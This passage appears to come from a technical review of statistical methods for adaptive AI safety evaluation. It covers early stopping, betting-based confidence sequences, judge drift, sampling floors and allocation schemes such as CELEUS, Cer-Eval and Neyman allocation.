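Hadad and colleagues suggest that weighting the difference between A's and B's failure rates directly may be more robust to changes over time than subtracting two reweighted estimates. If both rates change by the same amount, every term has the same mean difference, so the weights do not affect the target. But if the patch helps A more than B, the difference changes, and the evaluator again has to choose which period to report.

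### Keeping the tests and the judge fixed

Freezing the test pool and the judge lets evaluators attribute a change in the failure rate to the model. But a frozen pool gradually becomes less informative, especially if developers train against the failures it reveals. Evaluators can keep one fixed pool for comparisons and keep changing another to find new failures. They can also run the new tests on the old version of the model, which requires extra tests but gives a fair comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 document includes scores for earlier models in its tables for this purpose.

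The evaluator may be unable to freeze a judge that another company hosts. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing in a fixed set of responses that humans have already graded. The evaluated system cannot affect these responses, so a change in the judge's scores on them indicates that the judge has changed. The method detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When a stricter grading prompt also set off the alarm for the system, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. But if the alarms for the judge and the system go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a real change in the system at the same time.

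If the judge changes midway and the evaluator saved the responses, the best repair is usually to grade all of them again under the final rule. In the running example, this takes 200 gradings but no new runs of the model. The original sampling probabilities remain correct for the new grades because the sampler selected tests using the old grades. The evaluator also has to recalculate any AIPW predictions, still using only earlier tests.

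If human grading is expensive, the evaluator can regrade a random sample of responses and use it to correct the average error in the old grades. But even after regrading, the revised rule still depends on the responses that prompted it. *Who Validates the Validators?* found that people adapted their criteria to the outputs they were grading, so a rule revised this way still needs a check on fresh responses.

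## Stopping early and checking results as they arrive

Evaluators often look at the results before testing ends, and a clear answer is a good reason to stop early. But the reweighted interval has its stated coverage only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. If the evaluator keeps checking the results and uses them to decide when to stop, the coverage of a 95% interval can fall well below 95%.

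### What repeated looks do to a 95% interval

Suppose the evaluator in the running example calculates a 95% interval for A's failure rate after every 20 tests, up to ten times, and is willing to stop after any of them. Each interval is another chance to miss the true rate. With independent data and normally distributed estimates, at least one of the ten intervals misses in about 19% of runs. With 20 intervals the figure is about 25%, and with no limit on the number of tests a miss is eventually certain. An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval lies below some threshold will often stop at an interval that misses the true rate.

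Checking results as they arrive does no harm if the evaluator always continues to the planned end and reports the interval from that point. Choosing when to stop based on the results makes the interval unreliable and can also bias the estimated failure rate.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. Constant allocation gives every test's term the same conditional variance, so in large samples the running total of errors behaves like that of ordinary independent data. The chance of a miss over ten looks is therefore the same 19%. Hsu and Shekhar, in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise warn that an AIPW interval for a fixed number of benchmark questions may lose its coverage when the data determine the stopping time.

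The problem is worse with small samples. In the running example, there is a 36% chance that the evaluator has seen no failure from A after the first 20 tests. In that case, the simpler reweighted interval is the single point 0%, and a rule that stops once the interval is less than 5 points wide would end the evaluation after those 20 tests.

If the evaluator can commit to checking the results only a few times, a wider interval is enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) uses Pocock's method from clinical trials, which applies the same stricter threshold at every check to keep the total error at 5%. With ten checks, each interval extends about 2.56 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, making it 30% wider. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost.

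The method assumes independent observations and roughly normal estimates. The same multiplier should also work for the running total in large samples, because constant allocation makes the total behave like independent data. It would not make an early check reliable for a category with no observed failures.

### Betting against a candidate failure rate

A confidence sequence lets the evaluator check the results any number of times. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any of them for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct one in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the rate.

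Take a candidate failure rate $c$. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each test, chooses a bet $b$ using only earlier results. The outcome $Y$ then multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + b\,(Y - c).$$

The bet must lie between $-1/(1-c)$ and $1/c$ so that the wealth cannot become negative. The gambler gains from failures if the bet is positive and from passes if it is negative. If the true rate is $c$, then $Y - c$ averages zero and the game is fair under any betting strategy, so the gambler can expect to make money only if the candidate is wrong.

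Ville's inequality turns this into a test. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For example, a gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an average final wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator excludes a candidate once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20, and the sets of candidates that remain after each result form a 95% confidence sequence.

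For pass-or-fail tests, betting against a candidate failure rate $c$ amounts to guessing a different rate $g$. A failure multiplies the wealth by $g/c$ and a pass multiplies it by $(1-g)/(1-c)$. Suppose the candidate is 10% and the gambler always guesses 5%. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure halves it. After 20 passes the wealth is 2.95, and a failure reduces it to 1.47. Another 49 passes bring it above 20, so the evaluator can exclude 10% after 70 tests with one failure. Without any failures, 56 tests would have been enough.

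A bolder gambler could guess a failure rate of 0%. The wealth would then reach 20 after 29 passes, the same number needed for the fixed-sample 95% upper limit to fall below 10%. But a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero permanently.

In practice the gambler bases the guess on the data, for example with the simple rule $g = (f + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $f$ failures in $n$ tests. The evaluator plays this game against every candidate rate at once. The next table compares the resulting intervals with Wilson intervals, which are valid for a single planned look. Each interval from the game excludes only the rates against which the gambler's wealth is 20 or more at that look, although the evaluator could also exclude any rate against which it had reached 20 earlier.

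| Results for A | Wilson 95% interval | Betting 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 60 tests | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 8.9% |
| 5 failures in 60 tests | 3.6% to 18.1% | 1.3% to 24.5% |
| 15 failures in 140 tests | 6.6% to 16.9% | 4.0% to 21.6% |

The last two rows are close to what the running example produces when A trails and when A leads. In those rows, the betting intervals are about 1.6 to 1.7 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

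In return, these confidence sequences remain valid even when the evaluator doesn't know the adaptive sampler's probabilities. The gambler bets on A only when the sampler tests A, so the gambler's wealth doesn't change on other tests. If each test of A fails with the same probability given the past, the game is fair however the sampler decides when to test A. The confidence sequence that Hadad and colleagues recommended therefore works even with a deterministic sampler.

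### Why small sampling probabilities still cost precision

The evaluator again needs the sampling probabilities when the reported quantity, such as a deployment-weighted failure rate, combines tests that the sampler chose at different rates. The gambler then bets on inverse-propensity terms instead of raw outcomes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) uses AIPW-type terms and proves that the intervals are valid however poor the predictions are. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) also proves coverage at any time and in finite samples, and in its experiments the intervals were not much wider than existing intervals designed for a single look at the data.

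But a large inverse-probability weight limits how much the gambler can bet. The search described earlier ran 80% of its tests in a category with 10% of the traffic, so a failure in the common category has a weight of 4.5. The gambler must bet little enough to survive such a failure on every draw, even though four in five draws come from the rare category. When the gambler bets against a candidate deployment failure rate of 10%, a draw without a failure can therefore multiply the wealth by at most 1.023, and excluding that rate takes 134 consecutive failure-free draws. If the search sampled in proportion to traffic, every failure would have a weight of 1, and 29 consecutive failure-free draws would be enough.

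Hsu and Shekhar study this effect for benchmarks with a fixed list of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, then choose questions that should make the confidence sequence shrink quickly. The lowest sampling probability of any question limits the size of the bets. If that probability is a tenth of what it would be under uniform sampling, the largest permitted bets against a candidate value of 10% fall from 0.91 to 0.10 in one direction and from 0.53 to 0.09 in the other.

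In their experiments with 500 questions, choosing questions to make the wealth grow quickly made the betting method much worse than uniform sampling, even when the program was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. They also tried multiplying the wealth by a likelihood ratio that compares the predicted probabilities with the closest set of probabilities whose average equals the candidate. This method is less sensitive to small sampling probabilities but more sensitive to bad predictions.

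No sampling rule was best in all five of the paper's simulated settings, which differed in how closely the new model resembled the earlier ones. Betting with uniform sampling was competitive in every setting. The paper is preliminary and its data are synthetic, but an evaluator who wants to stop early should probably compare any other sampling rule with uniform sampling before adopting it.

### CELEUS: combining predictions, corrections and a probability floor

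*CELEUS* (2026) shows that guided sampling can help when no sampling probability becomes too small. It starts with a fixed pool of $N$ test items and draws them without replacement. Before the evaluation, it gives each item $j$ a predicted loss $m_j$, which for a safety test would be a predicted probability of failure. After each new result, it forms a signal of the pool's overall failure rate:

$$\hat S_t = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{already tested}} Y_i \;+ \sum_{\text{not yet tested}} m_j\Big) + \frac{Y_{i_t} - m_{i_t}}{N\,e_t(i_t)}.$$

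The first part adds the observed losses to the predictions for the remaining items, which still include the item about to be tested. The second part is the prediction error on the new item, $i_t$, divided by that item's sampling probability. As with an AIPW term, the signal's mean given the past is exactly the pool's failure rate, even when the predictions are bad.

For example, suppose the model has been tested on 100 items from a pool of 1,000 and failed 10. The predictions for the other 900 add up to 72 failures, so the first part of the signal is (10 + 72)/1,000, or 8.2%. The next item has a predicted failure probability of 20%, and the sampler draws it with probability 1/450, twice its share under uniform sampling. The signal is 44.2% if the model fails this item and −0.8% if it passes.

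The sampler favors items whose predicted loss seems most likely to be wrong. The true losses aren't known in advance, so it uses disagreement between predictions as a guide. In the main experiments, the sampler compared two scores for each item. One recorded whether a smaller model gave a different answer from the evaluated model, and the other measured how widely the evaluated model spread its probability over the possible answers.

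CELEUS also gives every remaining item at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. This limits the factor that multiplies a prediction error to 2.5 times its value under uniform sampling, so the bets do not have to become tiny.

The method then rescales the signals to lie between 0 and 1 and bets on them as before. For each candidate rate, it bets half the starting wealth that the true rate is higher and half that it is lower, which gives a confidence sequence for the pool. To cover the wider population the pool came from, CELEUS adds a margin that depends only on the pool's size. With its default settings, the margin is ±0.6 points for a pool of 68,221 items but ±4.7 points for a pool of 1,000. The full interval can be less than 5 points wide only if the pool has more than about 3,500 items. To get an interval that narrow, an evaluator with a smaller safety benchmark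 would have to report the failure rate on that benchmark alone.

The experiments stopped once the interval was at most 5 points wide. They covered sentiment classification (SST-2), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and news classification (AG News).

| Median number of items evaluated | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, standard betting | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without predictions or guided sampling | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
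| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The reported saving of 54% to 62% is measured from the first row to the last. Much of it comes from the new signal and interval construction, which the middle row includes. Adding predictions and guided sampling reduced the number of items by a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News.

These savings are only in labels, because the sampler requires the evaluated model's outputs for the whole pool before it starts. They help when the main cost is human grading, but not when it is running long agentic tests. The 5-point target is also too wide to be very useful for a failure rate near 1%.

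### Why Cer-Eval can lose its guarantee

*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tests by dividing the test items into groups with similar losses, then repeatedly sampling from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. A few tests are enough for a group in which the model passes nearly everything or fails nearly everything. In experiments with GPT-4o on three benchmarks, the method needed 20% to 40% fewer tests than the full benchmark, with a stated confidence of 95%.

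The proof assumes that a suitable set of groups is given, but the practical algorithm forms the groups from the items it has already evaluated and revises them as results arrive. *CELEUS* criticizes this step because the same results determine both the groups and the intervals. A grouping chosen for its low observed variance tends to look more uniform than it is, for much the same reason that the best-scoring of many prompts looks better than it is.

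*CELEUS* examines this weakness in a synthetic test, where Cer-Eval's interval missed the true value at the stopping time in 16.1% of trials and CELEUS's missed it in 2.1%, against a nominal 5%. The size of Cer-Eval's failure may be specific to the test. The criticism is that Cer-Eval's proof doesn't cover the algorithm as used, which doesn't rule out adaptive grouping in general. On MMLU, CELEUS needed 16% to 37% fewer labels than Cer-Eval to reach the same interval width, averaged over three random seeds for each pair of models.

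A safety evaluator could avoid the problem by forming the groups from an earlier model's results or from a pilot sample that is not used to compute the final interval.

### Auditing for a weak subgroup

An evaluator may not need to estimate a failure rate to find out whether a serious weakness exists. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the claim that the model meets a minimum score on every subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of the inputs, such as 5%. The auditor can choose a different subgroup for each test based on earlier results, and can stop at any time. The auditor does not need to fix the sampling strategy beforehand or know any sampling probabilities.

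Wealth again measures the evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that every subgroup passes at least 90% of its tests, and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroup passes only 70%. A failure multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three failures at the start would raise the wealth to 27, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. If the auditor keeps testing a subgroup that really fails 30% of the time, rejection takes roughly 20 tests.

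This arithmetic agrees with the reported results. Zhou and colleagues simulated weaknesses in a model's answers to science questions. An auditor given the weak subgroup in advance typically needed 15 to 25 observations, and one that had to find the subgroup needed more. The most powerful version estimated the subgroup's failure rate as it went and divided its starting wealth among bets that began at different times, so that an unsuccessful early search did not use it all up.

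They also audited a program that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without seeing the category labels.

A model can't pass such an audit as quickly as it can fail. In Zhou and colleagues' method, a model passes when the test rejects a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a weak subgroup by the end of a set budget and keep testing weak subgroups from then on. They prove that before the budget runs out, even if this claim is false, no valid test can reject it more often than the permitted error rate allows. A pass shows only that this auditor failed to find a weakness. In the simulations, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor used a less capable strategy.

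The auditor can choose the subgroup but must then draw the test from it at random. If a red-teamer instead writes the hardest prompt they can think of, a failure shows that the prompt can make the model fail, but it does not measure how often the model fails in a subgroup of a stated size.

### Does optstop promise coverage?

The UK AI Security Institute's package, optstop, lets the evaluator check results during a run, but with a different guarantee. By default, it calculates a 97% Bayesian credible interval, which contains 97% of the probability given the data, a prior and a statistical model. It stops testing a group of items when that interval is less than 5 points wide, or when further tests have stopped making it noticeably narrower.

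Pilditch justifies the repeated checks with the Stopping Rule Principle. A Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not change the credible interval. If the failure rates of many models followed the prior, and the rest of the statistical model was correct, about 97% of the intervals would contain the true rate under any stopping rule. However, coverage can be much lower for a particular failure rate.

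Pilditch acknowledges the difference and describes optstop's guarantee as one of interval width, "not frequentist coverage calibration". In a simulation with 20 to 100 items and fixed sample sizes, the model's 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. The simulation involved no repeated looks, so the shortfall came from the intervals themselves.

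Stopping when an interval is narrow should distort the results less than stopping when it excludes an inconvenient value, because the width is less related to whether the estimate is too high or too low. But this rule can still end testing too early when the outcome of interest is rare, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

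The safeguard is meant for capability tests, in which a rare success may be the most important result. A safety evaluator has to score a failure as 1 to turn it on for a model that almost never fails. If the evaluator scores a safe response as 1, the model's score is near 100% and the safeguard stays off. With a simple uniform prior in place of the package's model, a 5-point interval requires about 70 passes in a row and a 1-point interval about 350.

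The lowest score in the nine main validation settings was about 5%, so none of them tested this safeguard, although Pilditch examined it separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests first using the package in "shadow mode", which runs every planned test but records where it would have stopped. The evaluator can then compare the early estimate with the full one to measure the effect of stopping early, but this comparison cannot reveal an error that both estimates share.

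### Choosing between reweighting and the freedom to stop

The table compares the methods for an evaluator who may want to stop early. The widths are for A's failure rate at the end of the running example.

| Method | Sampling probabilities | When the evaluator can stop | Main assumptions | Width, A leading / trailing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted AIPW | Known, with a lower limit | At the planned end | A large sample and a constant failure rate | 10 / 16 |
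| Betting on A's own tests | Not needed | At any time | A constant failure rate in A | 18 / 23 |
| Betting on inverse-propensity terms | Known and positive | At any time | Bounded outcomes | Depends on the smallest probabilities |
| Optstop | Not needed if the order is random | When its rule is met | A suitable prior and statistical model | Set by the user, 5 by default |

The betting interval's extra width also protects against errors caused by having few failures. At the planned end of testing, it contains A's true rate in more than 99% of the runs where A trails, compared with 84% for constant allocation. With 60 tests, the betting interval excludes a 10% failure rate only if the model never fails or fails at least 15 times.

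If the evaluator will certainly run all the planned tests and expects plenty of failures in every reported category, reweighted AIPW gives a narrower interval than betting does. If the evaluator also wants to check results at a few scheduled points, a Pocock adjustment would widen the interval less than switching to betting would. Betting on a category's own tests is safer when the category has only a few failures or the sampler left no usable probabilities, even if the evaluator never stops early.

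The evaluator can choose when to stop, but has to start a new game with a wealth of 1 after patching or otherwise changing the model.

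## Designing the sampling so that later estimates need less correction

Reweighting makes better use of the tests an adaptive sampler ran, but it can't replace the ones the sampler skipped. In the running example, if A trails at the halfway point, it gets about 60 tests, and the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 52 fresh random tests of A. If A leads, it gets about 140 tests, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 137 fresh random tests. Both figures assume constant allocation and a correct prediction.

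Losing eight tests out of 60 cancels most of what the second half contributes in a trailing run. The first 100 tests, for which a coin flip chose the family, already include about 50 tests of A, which leaves the second half adding the equivalent of only two more. If the trailing family's sampling probability were slightly lower, below about 8.6%, the reweighted estimate would be less precise than one from the first half alone, because constant allocation still gives some weight to the very noisy later terms.

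An evaluator can avoid most of this by deciding, before testing starts, which rates to report and how precise they need to be.

### Reserving tests for estimation

The simplest design separates the search from the estimate. The evaluator sets aside a fixed number of tests, draws them at random from the pool for each reported category, and calculates the failure rate from those tests alone.

Fifty reserved tests of A give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, whichever family the search tests more. The reweighted estimate is more precise over all runs, with a root mean squared error of 3.4 points. But it averages 1.6 points too low in the runs where A trails, while the reserved estimate has no such bias if the reserved results don't influence the search.

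A reserve also allows exact binomial limits, which work when failures are rare. A larger reserve makes it easier to support a true claim. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, the evaluator can claim a rate below 5% in 55% of runs with 59 tests, 76% with 93 and 87% with 124.

A reserve is the natural choice for a program like CART, which writes new tests in response to earlier results, because the search tests can change freely while the reserved tests come from a fixed pool. If the evaluator uses the search to decide which category to report, the reserved tests for that category must be new tests that didn't influence the choice. Hait recommends a held-out confirmatory stage after any extensive exploration, because even confidence sequences don't correct for an unrestricted search beforehand.

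Reserving 59 tests for each of CART's 12 default categories would use 708 of 1,000 available tests. A single reserve of 59 tests, drawn in proportion to traffic, could support the same claim about the overall failure rate. Reweighting is more attractive when the evaluator wants estimates for many categories, the pools are fixed, and the search already tests each category fairly often.

### Setting a minimum sampling probability

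A minimum sampling probability, or floor, limits how much precision the search can cost. If the sampler never gives a category a probability below $\varepsilon$, and the prediction is good, each AIPW term has a variance of at most about $p(1-p)/\varepsilon$. The variance of the average over $T$ tests is then at most about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varepsilon T}.$$

The estimate is therefore at least as precise as one from $\varepsilon T$ fresh tests. A poor prediction $m$ can add as much as $(m-p)^2/(\varepsilon T)$ to the variance.

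The next table shows the effect of changing the probability of choosing the trailing family in the second half of the running example. The last two columns give the number of fresh tests of A that would produce an equally precise estimate if A trails.

| Trailing family's probability, tests 101–200 | Tests diverted from the leading family | Fresh tests, ordinary AIPW | Fresh tests, constant allocation |
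|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 18 | 43 |
| 10% | 10 | 33 | 52 |
| 20% | 20 | 57 | 67 |
| 30% | 30 | 75 | 79 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the floor from 10% to 20% moves ten tests to the trailing family, but improves its estimate as much as 14 extra tests would under constant allocation, because the terms in the estimate become less uneven. If the true failure rates were 20% for the leading family and 10% for the trailing one, moving those ten tests would reduce the expected number of failures found by only one.

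Floors divert more tests from the search when there are many categories. Suppose a search has 1,000 tests and 12 categories, one of which fails 20% of the time while the others fail 2%. A floor of 2% per category diverts at least 220 tests from the worst category, so the search finds about 40 fewer failures than the 200 it would find by testing only that category. In return, each of the other 11 categories gets an estimate at least as good as one from about 20 fresh tests. But even 20 passes in a row would only lower the exact upper limit on the failure rate to 14%, so the evaluator would do better to reserve a larger sample for the few categories that matter most.

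The floors need not be equal. From Hait's variance formula, a deployment-weighted estimate with good predictions has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \frac{q_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)}{e_j}$$

if the sampling probabilities $e_j$ are constant. Categories with a large share of traffic $q_j$ should have higher floors, since a small probability there does the most damage.

### Samplers that leave the plain rate approximately normal

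If a sampler is stable, the evaluator can use the plain failure rate and its ordinary interval without weights. A sampler is stable if the number of tests in each category, divided by a number that doesn't depend on the results, approaches 1 as the evaluation grows. The plain rate's error is the sum of $Y_t - p$ over the category's tests, divided by the number of tests $N$. Each term has mean zero given the past. If $N$ is almost the same in every run, the sum also has a predictable variance, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, and it remains so after dividing by $N$. The sampler in the running example isn't stable, because A gets either 30% or 70% of the tests however long the evaluation lasts.

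Thompson sampling is not stable when several categories tie for the most failures. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain why with two tied options whose outcomes are normal with variance 1. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the current errors of the two averages, measured in standard errors, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of tests so far, out of $t$. The next test comes from A with probability

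$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_B}{t}}\,W_A - \sqrt{\frac{n_A}{t}}\,W_B\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both options have had the same number of tests, A's average is one standard error too high and B's is exactly right, this probability is 76%. A longer evaluation doesn't help, because errors measured in standard errors don't shrink. The same luck that distorts the estimate therefore keeps steering the sampler.

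Yan and Zhong offer two remedies. One multiplies the variance of the random draws by a factor $\sigma$ that grows slowly with the length of the evaluation, which divides the expression in brackets by $\sqrt\sigma$. They suggest $(1+\log\log T)^2$, which is about 7 for 200 tests and would reduce the 76% to 60%. The other keeps the usual draws but adds a bonus like UCB1's to each. Under either rule, tied leaders end up with equal shares of the tests, and the number of tests of every other option also settles. The ordinary interval then has the right coverage in large samples, both for one option and for the difference between two.

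The simulation had six options with normal outcomes, three of them tied for best. Over 5,000 runs, the ordinary 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage under both modified rules and clearly less under standard Thompson sampling.

The modified rules spend more tests on options that are not the best. Under variance inflation, such an option gets about

$$\frac{2\sigma\log(T/\sigma)}{\Delta^2}$$

tests, where $\Delta$ is its distance from the best option in standard deviations of a single outcome. For failure rates near 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points is about a third of a standard deviation. As a rough guide, the formula then gives the category with fewer failures about 1,000 of 3,200 tests. The usual formula for Thompson sampling gives about 150. For a 200-test evaluation, the new formula gives more than 400, so it can't describe a run of that length. The proof also assumes normal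 draws, whereas CART uses Beta distributions.

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) instead modifies EXP3, a rule that adjusts an explicit set of sampling probabilities after each result. The modified rule adds a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. This penalty creates a single best division of tests among tied categories, which would otherwise be left to chance because every division is equally good for the search. The rule also keeps every probability at or above $h_T/\sqrt T$, where $h_T$ grows slowly.

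Regret is the number of failures the search misses by not always testing the worst category. Halder and colleagues prove that no rule can be stable under their definition if its regret never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt T$, the best achievable growth rate in the worst case. Their own rule exceeds that rate only by powers of $\log T$.

Those powers matter at realistic budgets. One of their example settings is $h_T = (\log T)^2$. With two categories, the floor can't exceed 50%, but this setting would put it above 50% until the evaluation had about 58,000 tests. With a million tests, the floor would still be 19%. An evaluator could multiply it by a small constant without affecting the large-sample theory, but the theory doesn't determine which constant to use.

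Halder and colleagues also bound the distance between the error's true distribution and a normal one, but the bound contains an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the bound for two categories and 100,000 tests would be about 1.8 under the same settings, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Their simulations are more encouraging. With three pass-or-fail options that each succeeded 70% of the time, each option's share of the 100,000 draws settled near a third and the errors looked normal. The floor they report for these runs, $(\log T)^3/\sqrt T$, would be 4.8 at that length, so they presumably used a smaller one.

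### When only the reported rate has to settle

A stable sampler makes the number of tests in every category predictable, which is more than a single reported rate requires. In *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments*, Shen, Zenati and colleagues (2026) replace this with a weaker condition, directional stability, under which the data only have to provide a predictable amount of information about the reported quantity.

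Suppose categories B and C tie for the highest failure rate and A's rate is clearly lower. Thompson sampling divides its tests between B and C unpredictably, but Shen and colleagues cite a recent proof that the number of tests in a category like A stabilizes. The error in A's plain rate can therefore be approximately normal even though the sampler as a whole is unstable. For a deployment-weighted rate, the number of tests needs to be stable only in the categories that contribute noticeably to the rate's variance.

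Shen and colleagues conclude that when the condition holds, the evaluator does not need the square-root-propensity weights used in constant allocation. Estimators that are efficient for independent data remain efficient, and propensity weighting would only make them less precise. Shen and colleagues verify the condition for LinUCB, a sampler that uses features of each test and a linear model of the outcome.

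The result is less directly useful for failure rates, because the theory assumes a correct linear model and normal noise with the same variance everywhere. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome changes with its failure rate, from 0.09 at 10% to 0.16 at 20%. Directional stability is also a property of the sampler over many runs, so the evaluator can't confirm it from a single run.

None of these results guarantees coverage in a small evaluation. A stable sampler can still leave a category with too few failures for a normal interval. Some bias also remains, and it shrinks very slowly in tied categories under UCB1. For a budget of a few hundred tests, the plain interval therefore needs to be checked by simulation, just like the reweighted one, and the simulation needs to include tied categories.

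### Allocating tests to the reported rate

If the overall failure rate matters more than finding failures, the evaluator can choose the allocation that estimates it best. For a deployment-weighted rate, Neyman allocation gives category $j$ a share of the tests proportional to

$$q_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

A category gets more tests if it has more traffic or if its outcomes are harder to predict. When the cost per test differs between categories, the evaluator divides each category's share of the tests by the square root of its cost per test, then rescales the shares to sum to one.

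In the earlier example of a common and a rare category, Neyman allocation gives the common one 76% of the tests.

| Allocation of 1,000 tests | Common / rare | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures | 200 / 800 | 0.90 |
| In proportion to traffic | 900 / 100 | 0.58 |
| Neyman | 759 / 241 | 0.52 |

About 340 tests under Neyman allocation would give as precise an estimate as the search's 1,000 tests. Neyman allocation needs only 18% fewer tests than sampling in proportion to traffic, which is simpler and doesn't require guessing the failure rates.

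An evaluator can guess the rates from an earlier model or learn them during the evaluation. Learning them makes the sampler adaptive, but a small change in the estimated rates changes the Neyman shares only slightly, whereas in a search for the worst category it can change which category ranks worst. Hait proves for a similar rule that the shares settle if the sampler keeps exploring at a slowly declining rate. For rare failures, the evaluator should also assume some minimum variance, because a category with no failures so far would otherwise appear to need no more tests.

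Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, avoid adapting to the results by using a cheaper model to set the allocation before anyone grades the target model. The cheaper model answers each question ten times. Its answers are then grouped by meaning, and the questions are divided into five groups according to how much the answers vary. Writing $N_h$ for the number of questions in group $h$ and $s_h$ for the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the method gives the group a number of labels proportional to

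$$N_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)} + 0.75\right).$$

It draws questions at random within each group and weights the group averages by group size, so the estimate is unbiased even if the cheaper model is a poor guide.

On four question-answering benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same mean squared error, and 22.9% fewer on average. Because the method adds 0.75 to a square root that can't exceed 0.5, it samples no group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. In one set of experiments, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of that of uniform sampling. The best possible allocation among the same groups would have achieved 82.8%, so a better guess at the variances would have barely reduced the error.

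Liu and colleagues also tried an importance-weighted method that chose individual questions by the cheaper model's uncertainty, but it did no better than uniform sampling. When the cheaper model was confident about a question and the target model was not, the method rarely chose that question and gave it a very large weight when it did. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if a small model reliably refuses a request that the larger target model sometimes answers.

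### Using results from earlier models

Larger savings are possible when many earlier models have taken the same tests. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* describes Factorized Active Querying, which represents each earlier model and each question by a short list of numbers. How well a model's list matches a question's list predicts whether the model will answer correctly. For a new model, the method updates the model's list after every answer. It first favors questions that improve the predictions, and later those whose outcomes are most uncertain. The estimate has the AIPW form.

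The experiments used results from about 2,200 earlier models to evaluate 2,200 newer ones on two collections of 9,500 and 12,000 questions. When the earlier models' results were complete, the method was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage, including for the newest models. Its effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative at each budget.

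The gain depends heavily on that history. It was modest with only 0.1% of the earlier results. In a test on a new benchmark with no earlier results, where the program borrowed information from another benchmark, the gain was at most a factor of 1.32. According to the paper, the program should do no better than uniform sampling without useful side information. An evaluator shouldn't plan on a fivefold saving for a private safety test set, because it may have results from only a handful of earlier models, and rare failures are harder to predict than wrong answers to exam questions.

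By default, the program gives every question at least 5% of its probability under uniform sampling, so a prediction error can count up to 20 times as much. A simple interval with guaranteed coverage in finite samples has to allow for that worst case. With 1,200 labels, it would extend 157 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is useless for a rate between 0% and 100%. The method relies on a large-sample interval instead. An evaluator who wants a finite-sample guarantee needs a higher floor, such as the 40% in CELEUS, or a method that adapts to the observed variance.

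Sometimes an evaluator must choose between running new tasks and repeating the same ones. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 outputs. Its method runs every task once and repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks, with all the runs selected before any outcome is seen. If the repeated runs mostly agree, the skipped runs would probably agree too, so the interval around the estimate can be narrower. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs at random, this method gave narrower 95% intervals on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals apply only to the planned runs of those 880 tasks. For estimates about a wider population of tasks, a new task is usually more useful than a repeat.

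### One overall rate, several or one for every category

The number of tests needed can depend more on how many guarantees the evaluator reports than on how the tests are allocated. Hait compares three designs for evaluators who want to check results continuously. To estimate one overall rate, the evaluator draws tests in proportion to traffic and maintains a single confidence sequence. To cover several possible traffic mixes, the evaluator can use one shared set of tests to update a separate sequence for each mix. To give a guarantee for every category, the evaluator maintains a sequence for each one, and their traffic-weighted sum gives an interval for the overall rate.

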